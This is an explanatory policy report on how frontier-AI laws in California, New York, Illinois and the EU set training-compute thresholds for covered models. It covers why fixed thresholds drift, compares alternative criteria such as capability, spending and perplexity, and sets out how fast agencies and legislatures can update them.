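# Who sets the threshold for regulated AI models: agency updating versus definitions fixed in statute

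## What a covered-model definition does and who can change it

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws that place special duties on the developers of the most advanced AI models. A covered model is one that meets the definition in such a law, whether the law calls it a "frontier model", as the American states do, or a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", as the EU does. Most of these definitions set a numerical threshold, usually for the amount of computation used to train the model. According to Sexton (2026), *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, the threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses 10^26.

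AI develops fast enough that a sensible threshold can become a poor one within a few years. Lawmakers therefore have to decide who may change it. They can write the threshold into the law, where it stays until they pass another law, or they can give an agency some power to revise it.

### Why some laws reach only the most advanced models

The usual reason for regulating frontier models is that nobody fully knows what a new one can do. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes these models as likely to be highly capable across many tasks, with some abilities that developers cannot readily predict before building the model and may not discover right away. Some of those abilities could be dangerous.

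California's legislature had a second reason, which was to spare smaller companies. In the findings that open SB 53, it calls for warning of serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation). It also concedes that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state may then need another law.

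A definition of this kind leaves out smaller models and the systems built around models. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, who annotated AI definitions for Aspen Digital, note scholars' objection that general-purpose models of every size give rise to misinformation, bias and privacy violations. Sexton points out that software agents such as OpenClaw are systems built around a model, so rules that apply to models don't cover them. The state laws address a narrower set of harms. SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

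Developers of covered models have disclosure duties and some liability. Under SB 53, anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Only these large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

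Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the main difference from California and New York. In the EU, the provider of a covered model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer whose models all stay just under 10^26 operations has none of the duties in California's SB 53.

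### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Sexton compares it to counting bead movements on an abacus. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, often written FLOPS, which measures how fast a chip works. The same training run uses the same number of FLOP on a slow computer as on a fast one. The state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot get under the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

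A developer can estimate the total before training starts, from two quantities that it has to choose anyway:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the numerical values in the model that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (one multiplication and one addition), and working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. Lenhart and colleagues report that the European Commission's guidelines also treat compute as proportional to parameters multiplied by training examples.

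Take a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

That is just above the 10^26 threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the same model would use 9.6 × 10^25 operations and fall just below it. But SB 53 also counts the compute for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a developer near the threshold has to keep counting after the first training run ends. A little over 4 × 10^24 further operations would put this model over the threshold.

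A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to whether a law covers it, because many large models use only some of their parameters on each token. For these models, N should count only the active parameters. If our trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, the estimate would drop to 6 × 10^24, below even the EU's threshold.

The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 also changes how many developers a law reaches. By June 2025, at least 30 models had passed 10^25 and probably only a handful had passed 10^26, according to counts Sexton cites from the research group Epoch AI.

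### What a definition can measure

Legislators worry about risk rather than compute itself. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for a proxy, because more compute tends to produce more capability, and more capability tends to produce more risk. A definition can use compute, capability, risk, or something else. The table gives an example of each main criterion. Two of its sources never became lasting law: Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

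| Criterion | Example | When a developer can know |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | SB 53: more than 10^26 operations | Before training, by estimate |
| Training cost | SB 1047: more than $100 million at cloud prices when training starts | Before training, by estimate |
| Developer size | SB 53: revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Before training, though it can change before release |
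| Capability | EU AI Act: "high impact capabilities" | After training, by testing |
| Risk | Executive Order 14110: strong performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security | After training, and largely by judgement |
| Number of users | EU AI Act: registered end users and business users | After release |

The right-hand column matters because some duties begin before a model is finished. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it has started a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. A capability test cannot determine who is covered at that stage because there is no finished model to test, but it can still determine which duties apply between the end of training and release.

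California's SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology, when it proposes new definitions, to aim for ones that developers can apply before training or deployment, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Definitions based on compute do well on all three criteria, while those based on capability do badly on at least the first two.

However, a proxy such as compute can stop tracking what it stands for. Lenhart and colleagues warn that a compute threshold may encourage developers to tune their models to land beneath it, with no gain in safety. Better training methods also yield more capability from the same compute, which is the main reason a fixed threshold becomes outdated. A capability test avoids both problems because it assesses the model itself, but it is hard to run. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to score models, give only a rough picture of a system that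 can do thousands of different things, and two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model shows "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks. Risk is even harder to measure, although a definition based on it could exclude a model that is very capable but demonstrably safe.

Revenue sorts developers by their ability to bear the cost of compliance but indicates little about any particular model. The number of users is a rough guide to how widely a harm might spread, but hardly anyone proposes it as a test on its own. Thresholds can also depend on the kind of training data. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

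Another, less familiar option is what the Institute for Law & AI paper calls an epistemic element, which would base coverage on whether regulators already understand a model. American chemicals law works this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and any substance not on the list counts as new and faces extra scrutiny. Under a similar rule for AI, models would leave the covered class as regulators became familiar with them. The scope would then move with the frontier without anyone changing a numerical threshold, but someone would still have to decide when a model had become familiar enough.

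How a law combines its criteria can matter as much as which ones it picks, because requiring a model to meet all of them creates a smaller class than requiring any one. New York's RAISE Act originally required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), so a cheap model would not have been covered however much compute it used. The EU treats its criteria as alternatives. A model that passes 10^25 operations is presumed to belong in the class, but the Commission can also designate a model below that line because of its capabilities or impact.

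### Who writes the definition

A legislature writes a statutory definition into law, while an agency sets a regulatory definition by issuing a rule. The EU's AI Act is formally a "regulation," but it belongs with the statutes because the EU's legislature passed it.

Agencies in the United States can generally make binding rules only when the legislature grants them that power by statute. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives an example from federal pesticide law, in which Congress defined "pest" to include any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one, so the agency can extend the definition itself.

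A legislature can amend its own statute or pass a new one that displaces an agency's rule. An agency can amend its own rules but generally cannot override a definition in the statute. If a statute sets the threshold at 10^26 and gives the agency no power to change it, an agency that comes to think 10^25 would be wiser can do little more than publish a report saying so. Many regulatory schemes combine a broad definition in the statute with a more detailed one from the agency.

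Some instruments fit neither category neatly. An executive order can direct agencies much as a statute would, but the president can withdraw it without Congress. Official guidance has less legal authority. The European Commission's guidelines give 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, images or video as an "indicative criterion" for the EU's wider class of general-purpose models. They allow exceptions in both directions, and the Commission can revise the number by issuing new guidelines.

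A legislature can let an outside body update a definition. Van Arsdale and Frazier point out that federal law defines "drug" partly by reference to current and future editions of the United States Pharmacopoeia, a published reference work. A federal agency cannot incorporate future editions this way because its regulation must name a particular version.

### Five ways to divide the power

Legislatures and presidents have tried a range of arrangements for AI. In order of how much they leave to an agency, they are:

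1. The statute fixes the number. SB 1047 would have done this with its $100 million cost floor, which only a new statute could have altered.

2. The statute fixes the number and an agency recommends changes. SB 53 works like this. Every year, starting by January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions, and the legislature may ignore the advice.

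3. The agency may adjust the number within limits. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would let a Commerce Department official raise the 10^26 threshold but never lower it. The bill has since gone through a revision, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

4. A placeholder number applies until the agency issues its own definition. Executive Order 14110 set 10^26 operations on these terms and told the Commerce Department to write the lasting version.

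5. The agency defines the class from scratch. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme, contains no number at all. It leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide, using classified tests of hacking ability, when a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

Some arrangements fall between agency updating and definitions fixed in statute. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill under which the Secretary of Energy could formally propose a new definition, rather than only advise Congress, but the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

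Definitions also differ in what they let an agency change. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the official could change the compute threshold and the financial thresholds for larger developers, but a model would still need to pass a compute test. Executive Order 14110 let the Commerce Department choose the "set of technical conditions", so the department could have replaced compute with another measure. That wider power matters if compute stops tracking capability, because no compute threshold would then pick out the right models. SB 1047 let an agency reset the compute threshold from 2027 but permanently fixed the cost floor, so lowering the compute threshold could never have brought in a model that cost less than $100 million to train from scratch.

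## How a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

A threshold of 10^26 operations becomes both underinclusive and overinclusive over time. It becomes underinclusive as training methods improve, because a developer can stay under the threshold and still match models that once needed more than 10^26 operations. Chips also get cheaper and budgets grow, so unremarkable models end up over the threshold, making it overinclusive. By 2030, it could exclude a small model that is more capable than anything available when the law passed, and cover two hundred others that nobody is especially worried about.

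### Matching old models with less compute

Suppose that reaching a certain level of capability takes C₀ operations today, and that better methods divide the requirement by g every year. After t years it is:

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

Take g = 3 and start from 10^26. After three years:

10^26 / 3^3 = 10^26 / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold every ln 10 / ln g years, or about every 2.1 years when g is 3. California's threshold is 10^26 operations and the EU's is 10^25, so in about two years a new model at the EU's threshold could match one trained today at California's. After that, a developer could match today's 10^26 model while staying below both thresholds.

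The value of three for g is rounded from a published estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, calculated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was five to 14 months, which corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 5.3.

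*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives a newer, lower estimate. Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, and six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains simply multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient, so g is about 1.9 a year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would still take about 1.5 × 10^25 operations three years later.

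However, those training runs were ten million times smaller than a 10^26 run. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little for small models but a lot for large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model on each token, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 at 10^25. An estimate of g from tiny models therefore probably understates how fast a threshold near the frontier goes out of date.

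There are also signs that progress sped up in 2026. The evidence is about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(p) over that text, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown instead, since each further cut in loss takes more compute than the last.

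Loss falls when a developer spends more compute and also when it uses compute better, so we can't tell from the curve alone how much g has risen, and any rise may be temporary. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On that reading, the curve is steep because accumulated research took effect together. gw does not claim to be certain but calls this the explanation to beat, and it is hard to rule out with less than a year of data after the break.

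A legislature that fixes a threshold is in effect guessing what g will be for as long as the statute lasts. Under the estimates above, the compute needed to match a 10^26 model could fall below 10^25 within a year and a half, or it could take nearly four years to fall that far.

### More models over the line

Growth in computing power, by contrast, brings more models above a fixed threshold. By an early count from Epoch AI, only two models had used more than 10^23 operations in 2020, but developers released more than 40 in 2023 alone, and training runs of that size had become ordinary. US export thresholds for supercomputers had the same problem decades earlier.

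*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass the thresholds now in law. Kumar and Manning start with the total computing power available for AI. Past training runs suggest that it grows 6.3-fold a year, while a separate forecast based on chip supply and spending suggests 3.4-fold. They give the lower figure three times as much weight, for an average of about 4.1-fold. They then assume that developers will use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

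The number of models also depends on how training compute is divided among them. The split was fairly steady from 2017 to 2023, with about 90% going to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, about 9% to models in the next factor of ten down, and so on. Kumar and Manning assume this will continue, and that the largest model takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. Their simulation draws models at random from each size band until the band's compute runs out. They ran it 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

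| By the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The class of models that California chose would grow more than tenfold in three years. When Kumar and Manning ran their simulation for 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell inside its 90% intervals, but they had built the simulation using data from those same years, which makes this a weaker test. Their counts are also likely to be too low, because the database they used includes only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or expensive.

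Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives numbers similar to Kumar and Manning's, but its method starts from investment in the largest training run. Its median projection is around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data.

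Nobody outside the developers can say exactly how many models are above the thresholds now. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 has 33 entries and stops around the middle of 2025. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. Only two of the 33 have a numerical estimate above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch AI labels speculative. Based on forecasts, which are still the best guide, perhaps 80 models will be above 10^25 and 25 or 30 above 10^26 at the end of 2026.

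Computing capacity has grown a little more slowly than Kumar and Manning assumed. Emberson estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This slower growth could put the true counts below the medians, though the gaps in the database have the opposite effect.

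Epoch AI's list also casts some doubt on how easily outsiders can verify a compute figure, a supposed advantage of using compute as a criterion. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 entries as high-precision. Where a developer has disclosed too little, it often infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method also assumes a stable relationship between compute and performance, so it overestimates compute as training becomes more efficient.

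### What training compute leaves out

The formula for C(t) assumes that capability comes from training a model from scratch with a given amount of compute. Developers can raise capability in at least three other ways, which a threshold on training compute measures poorly or not at all.

Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is one way a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. Say a company spends 2 × 10^26 operations on a large model and then 5 × 10^24 on a small one that learns from its answers. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fortieth of the compute. SB 53's running total for the small model doesn't include the compute used to train the separate large one. This matters more when a second company collects the answers through the first company's public service and trains its own model on them, because a company that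 trains both models is already a frontier developer on account of the large one.

The second is post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers use reinforcement learning and other methods to teach a model to solve problems, write code and follow instructions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts the operations used for reinforcement learning, but there is no reason to expect each one to add the same amount of capability as a pretraining operation. For a related reason, Epoch AI gives up on inferring compute from the scores of reasoning models such as o1 and o3.

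The third is the compute spent when a model runs. A model can write out thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, try a problem many times and keep the best attempt, or work for hours as an agent with software tools. None of this changes its training compute. In a study of whether AI progress has sped up, Epoch AI found an acceleration at about the time developers began to use more compute at run time and more reinforcement learning. The acceleration appeared on three of four measures, the exception being a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training has not focused on such constrained conditions, which is plausible but rests on a single test.

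OpenAI's small reasoning models show how these methods can combine. Epoch AI thinks that the full-size o1 used more than 10^25 operations and that o4-mini, released about four months later, probably used less. Yet o4-mini scored higher than o1 in competition mathematics, according to OpenAI's own published results. Both compute figures are guesses, but if they are right, a model below the threshold for the EU's presumption outperformed one above it on at least one skill within half a year.

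A growing share of compute is also going to running models. Kumar and Manning already assumed that training models for release would take less than half of total compute. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. A user can therefore get more out of the same model a year after its release, but the compute figure that decided its legal status will not have changed.

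### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds have known about most of these problems from the start. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, but should not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. Evaluations of the model would determine those precautions. They also expected regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures.

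Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, was much more sceptical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, also from 2024, Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Small models kept outperforming larger and older ones, and techniques applied after pretraining produced large gains with little extra compute. Hooker concluded that compute thresholds, as governments were then using them, were likely to fail to reduce risk. Hooker recommended that governments that kept them anyway should at least adjust them as the distribution of new models changed and combine them with other indicators.

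Two years on, Hooker's technical point looks strong, because the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024 made large gains that pretraining compute did not predict. But later work has not abandoned compute as a filter. Kumar and Manning (2025) agree with Heim and Koessler that compute is a useful first test, and object only to keeping the threshold fixed. They suggest that as more models cross the threshold, governments either lighten the duties on less risky models or exclude some of them from the regulated class.

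Of the two kinds of drift, overinclusion is easier to repair. It takes up money and attention, but a second stage can clear the models that turn out to be harmless. Underinclusion is harder to repair because a regulator that examines only models above the threshold will miss a dangerous one below it. The filter argument is therefore strongest for a law that has a second stage and some way to cover models below the threshold. The EU's AI Act has both, at least on paper, through its presumption and the Commission's power of designation. The argument is weaker for SB 53, which has neither.

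Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the developers with the most compute will usually find a new capability first, since they benefit from better methods too. This partly answers the worry about underinclusion, because governments and companies have time to study the capability and prepare before models trained with less compute can match it. If a frontier law exists because nobody fully knows what a new model can do, a small model that repeats what last year's large one did is less of a concern. But if the worry is that someone will use a model to make a weapon, the fact that an earlier model had the same capability doesn't help much.

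### Thresholds that adjust themselves

A legislature that expects a threshold to need changing can try to write the changes into the statute in advance. American merger law does this for the threshold above which companies must notify the government before merging. In 2000 Congress set the main threshold at $50 million and told the Federal Trade Commission to adjust it every year, from 2005, for the change in gross national product. By 2025 the threshold had reached $126.4 million without a new vote in Congress. The commission exercises no judgement in the adjustment, because it calculates the new figure from an official statistic and publishes it.

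Copying this for AI is difficult, because the two kinds of drift call for opposite adjustments. To keep covering models of a fixed capability, the threshold should fall by a factor of g each year. To keep covering only the frontier, it should rise with the largest training runs, which Epoch AI's median projection has growing 4.6-fold a year. Starting from 10^26, three years of each gives:

fixed capability, g = 3: 10^26 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

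fixed distance from the frontier: 10^26 × 4.6^3 ≈ 9.7 × 10^27

The second number is about 2,600 times the first. The choice of index depends on the law's purpose, which the legislature has to settle before any automatic formula can take over. The threshold needs to fall if the law addresses specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and rise if it addresses unfamiliar abilities or is meant to spare smaller companies.

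Lowering the threshold over time would amount to setting it in what researchers call effective compute, which is the number of operations a developer used multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. This would correct directly for better algorithms. But no government agency publishes g the way the Commerce Department publishes gross national product, and the estimates above range from 1.8 to 5.3. Someone would have to choose a method for estimating g, and over three years, using 5.3 instead of 1.8 would change the threshold by a factor of about 25.

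Kumar and Manning describe a rising threshold that needs no growth rate, which they call a frontier-connected threshold. At the start of each three-month period, a regulator would note the largest training run so far. Any model trained in that period would have extra duties if it used at least a tenth as much compute as that run. In their simulation, this threshold covers a median of 14 to 16 new models every year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. Raising the cutoff to about a third of the largest run lowers the median to between 6 and 8. An agency could plan its staff around numbers like these, which it could not do with a class that grows from 7 to 81.

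With a moving threshold, if one company trains a model 20 times larger than any before it, every rival drops out of the covered class at the next update, although none of their models has become safer. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the approach makes sense only if risk depends on a model's position relative to the frontier and not just on the absolute amount of compute. The regulator must also know the size of the largest run. Developers often keep that secret, so the regulator would need the power to demand disclosure, and someone would have to resolve disputes about what counts.

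Legislators have also tried to keep definitions current by describing a model's capabilities. An early draft of SB 1047 covered models that could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and the EU's AI Act refers to the capabilities of the "most advanced models". Such descriptions keep their meaning as methods improve. But a developer can't tell from them whether its next model is covered, so a regulator or a court has to decide which benchmarks to use and how closely a model's performance must match.

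### Spending by the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed another way around the problem in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would apply frontier rules to companies instead of individual models, with a trigger such as how much a company spends on AI research and development. They reasoned that many of the risks depend on how a company works, including how well it protects its models from theft and what it does with them internally before release.

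A trigger based on a company's annual spending avoids most of the problems caused by what training compute leaves out. If the trigger is $1 billion, a company that spends $3 billion is covered whether the money goes to pretraining, reinforcement learning or experiments, and whatever the size of its individual models. It gains nothing by stopping a training run just short of 10^26 operations, and it doesn't have to work out whether distillation counts.

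Epoch AI estimates that spending on the largest training cluster grows about threefold a year, while the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold. A threshold in dollars would therefore become overinclusive more slowly than one in operations, because it filters out the effect of cheaper hardware, but it would still go out of date as budgets grew. It would be no better than a compute threshold at catching dangerous models, and may be worse. A small company with good methods, or one that distils other companies' models, could build something dangerous for far less than $1 billion, and better methods and cheaper chips keep lowering the price.

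A legislature could index the dollar figure to inflation, as is done with merger thresholds, though inflation is far slower than these growth rates. Someone would also have to define research spending, decide how to treat subsidiaries and discounted cloud computing, and audit the accounts. SB 53's revenue test avoids some of this work because companies already report revenue. But that test only adds duties for the largest frontier developers and doesn't cover any developer that the compute threshold misses.

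### The perplexity proposal

The newest candidate measures the model's ability to predict. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post in which OpenAI released its loss figures, proposes perplexity as a way to compare developers' models and as a basis for shared safety standards. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the next token is, on average, as uncertain for the model as the result of a fair coin toss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of modern AI consists of ways to use what a model learns from predicting the next token, so progress at that task should be tracked. Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would exceed a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone.

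Defining covered models by perplexity would correct the part of the drift that g describes, at least for pretraining. If a better method or better data lets a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the model gets the same score and the same legal treatment, and nobody has to estimate the rate of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called perplexity a good candidate for one tracking measure in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

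Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and as Lorica summarises the reply, a limit on pretraining would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. A lab waiting at a limit could also use the time to find better ways to train.

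Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress perplexity misses. Among models with downloadable weights and equally good pretraining, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and under a real cap it might well not, because companies would shift their effort to whatever the cap left free. A compute threshold at least counts the operations used in reinforcement learning, which perplexity ignores.

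Perplexity is also harder to measure than its formula suggests. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, notes that it depends on how a model divides text into tokens, the size of the model's vocabulary and the test text. Developers can correct for the differences in tokens by reporting loss per byte, but the choice of text is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI tested on its own code, which its rivals can't see, and a model trained on the test text, or on something close to it, will get a misleadingly low score.

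A shared perplexity measure needs someone to pick the text, keep it secret and run the test. Someone must also set the limits and raise them when the safeguards are ready. OpenAI's proposal leaves the limits to agreement among the companies. A statute that adopted perplexity would have to let an agency set the limits or require the legislature to approve each new one.

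## How long rulemaking and legislative amendment take

The usual case for letting an agency set the threshold starts with speed. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that agencies can update their rules more quickly and easily than Congress can amend its laws. This is mostly right as a claim about procedure. US officials once changed a regulatory limit nine days after announcing the change, while a $50 billion threshold for large banks that Congress enacted in 2010 stood for almost eight years.

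But procedure explains only some of the delay. Export limits on supercomputers are the closest precedent for compute thresholds. The longest delays there occurred because officials didn't use their power to act and because the unit of measurement was no longer useful.

### A federal rule change, step by step

Suppose a federal agency has the power to set the compute threshold and wants to lower it from 10^26 to 10^25. Unless an exception applies, it has to follow notice and comment, the procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946:

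1. Staff draft the new definition and the reasons for it. No general deadline applies.
2. If the change is significant enough, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the draft. OIRA is a White House office that coordinates between agencies and checks their estimates of costs and benefits.
3. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments, usually for 30 to 60 days.
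4. The agency answers the significant comments. If it changes the proposal in a way that commenters could not have anticipated, it normally has to ask for comments again.
5. OIRA reviews the final version of a significant rule.
6. The agency publishes the final rule, which takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days later for a major rule.

The executive order that governs OIRA allows it 90 days for each review, with extensions. If both reviews take that long, and the comment period and the final delay take 60 days each, the waiting alone comes to:

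90 + 60 + 90 + 60 = 300 days

Drafting the rule and answering comments take additional time. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the time from the start of notice and comment to the final rule at several months to several years. In 2009, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 16 federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average from the start of work, with one taking nearly 14. Those were substantial rules, and changing one number should be easier. But that number determines which companies the law covers, so those companies have a strong reason to contest it.

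If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of about 2.5 in 300 days and by a factor of 81 in four years. An agency can allow for this by setting the threshold for the date the rule takes effect, but then it has to forecast the rate of progress.

### Ways to go faster

An agency can skip the comment period, the delay before the rule takes effect, or both, if it has "good cause", meaning that the normal steps would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Courts read the exception narrowly and have little sympathy for an agency that created its own emergency by waiting. The sudden discovery that small models can do something dangerous might qualify, but a threshold that had been growing outdated for three years probably wouldn't.

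The Act also exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. It lets a rule that relieves a restriction take effect immediately, so an agency can raise a threshold slightly faster than it can lower one.

An agency can also issue an interim final rule and collect comments after it takes effect. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the chip designer Nvidia modified two of its products to fall outside the limits. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI about rules whose proxies fail, reports that on October 17, 2023, the department announced an interim final rule covering the modified chips. The department waived the usual 30-day delay, so the restriction took effect within a week. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said of any further redesign, "I'm going to control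 it the very next day." Yet a year had passed between the two rules, and little of it can have been spent on formal procedure, since the second rule took effect without waiting for comments.

Congress can also speed up rulemaking in the statute that authorizes it. It can shorten or eliminate the comment period, exempt the rule from OIRA review, or set a deadline for the final version. Deadlines are the weakest option, because the only remedy for missing one is usually a lawsuit. The law firm Davis Polk found that three years after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in response to the 2008 financial crisis, agencies had missed roughly 60% of the deadlines that had come due.

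### California rules and the legislative route

California's procedure resembles the federal one but has firmer time limits. An agency publishes a notice, takes comments for at least 45 days, and allows another 15 days if it makes substantial changes. It must finish within a year of the notice. The Office of Administrative Law then has 30 working days to approve or reject the rule, after checking that it is clear, necessary and within the agency's authority. Most rules take effect on the first day of a quarter, between one and four months after approval. The shortest ordinary route therefore takes about four to seven months from the notice. Emergency rules can take effect within weeks but expire after 180 days unless the agency renews them.

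Rulemaking often takes longer in practice. The California Privacy Protection Agency published its proposed rules on automated decision-making in November 2024, and the final rules took effect in January 2026.

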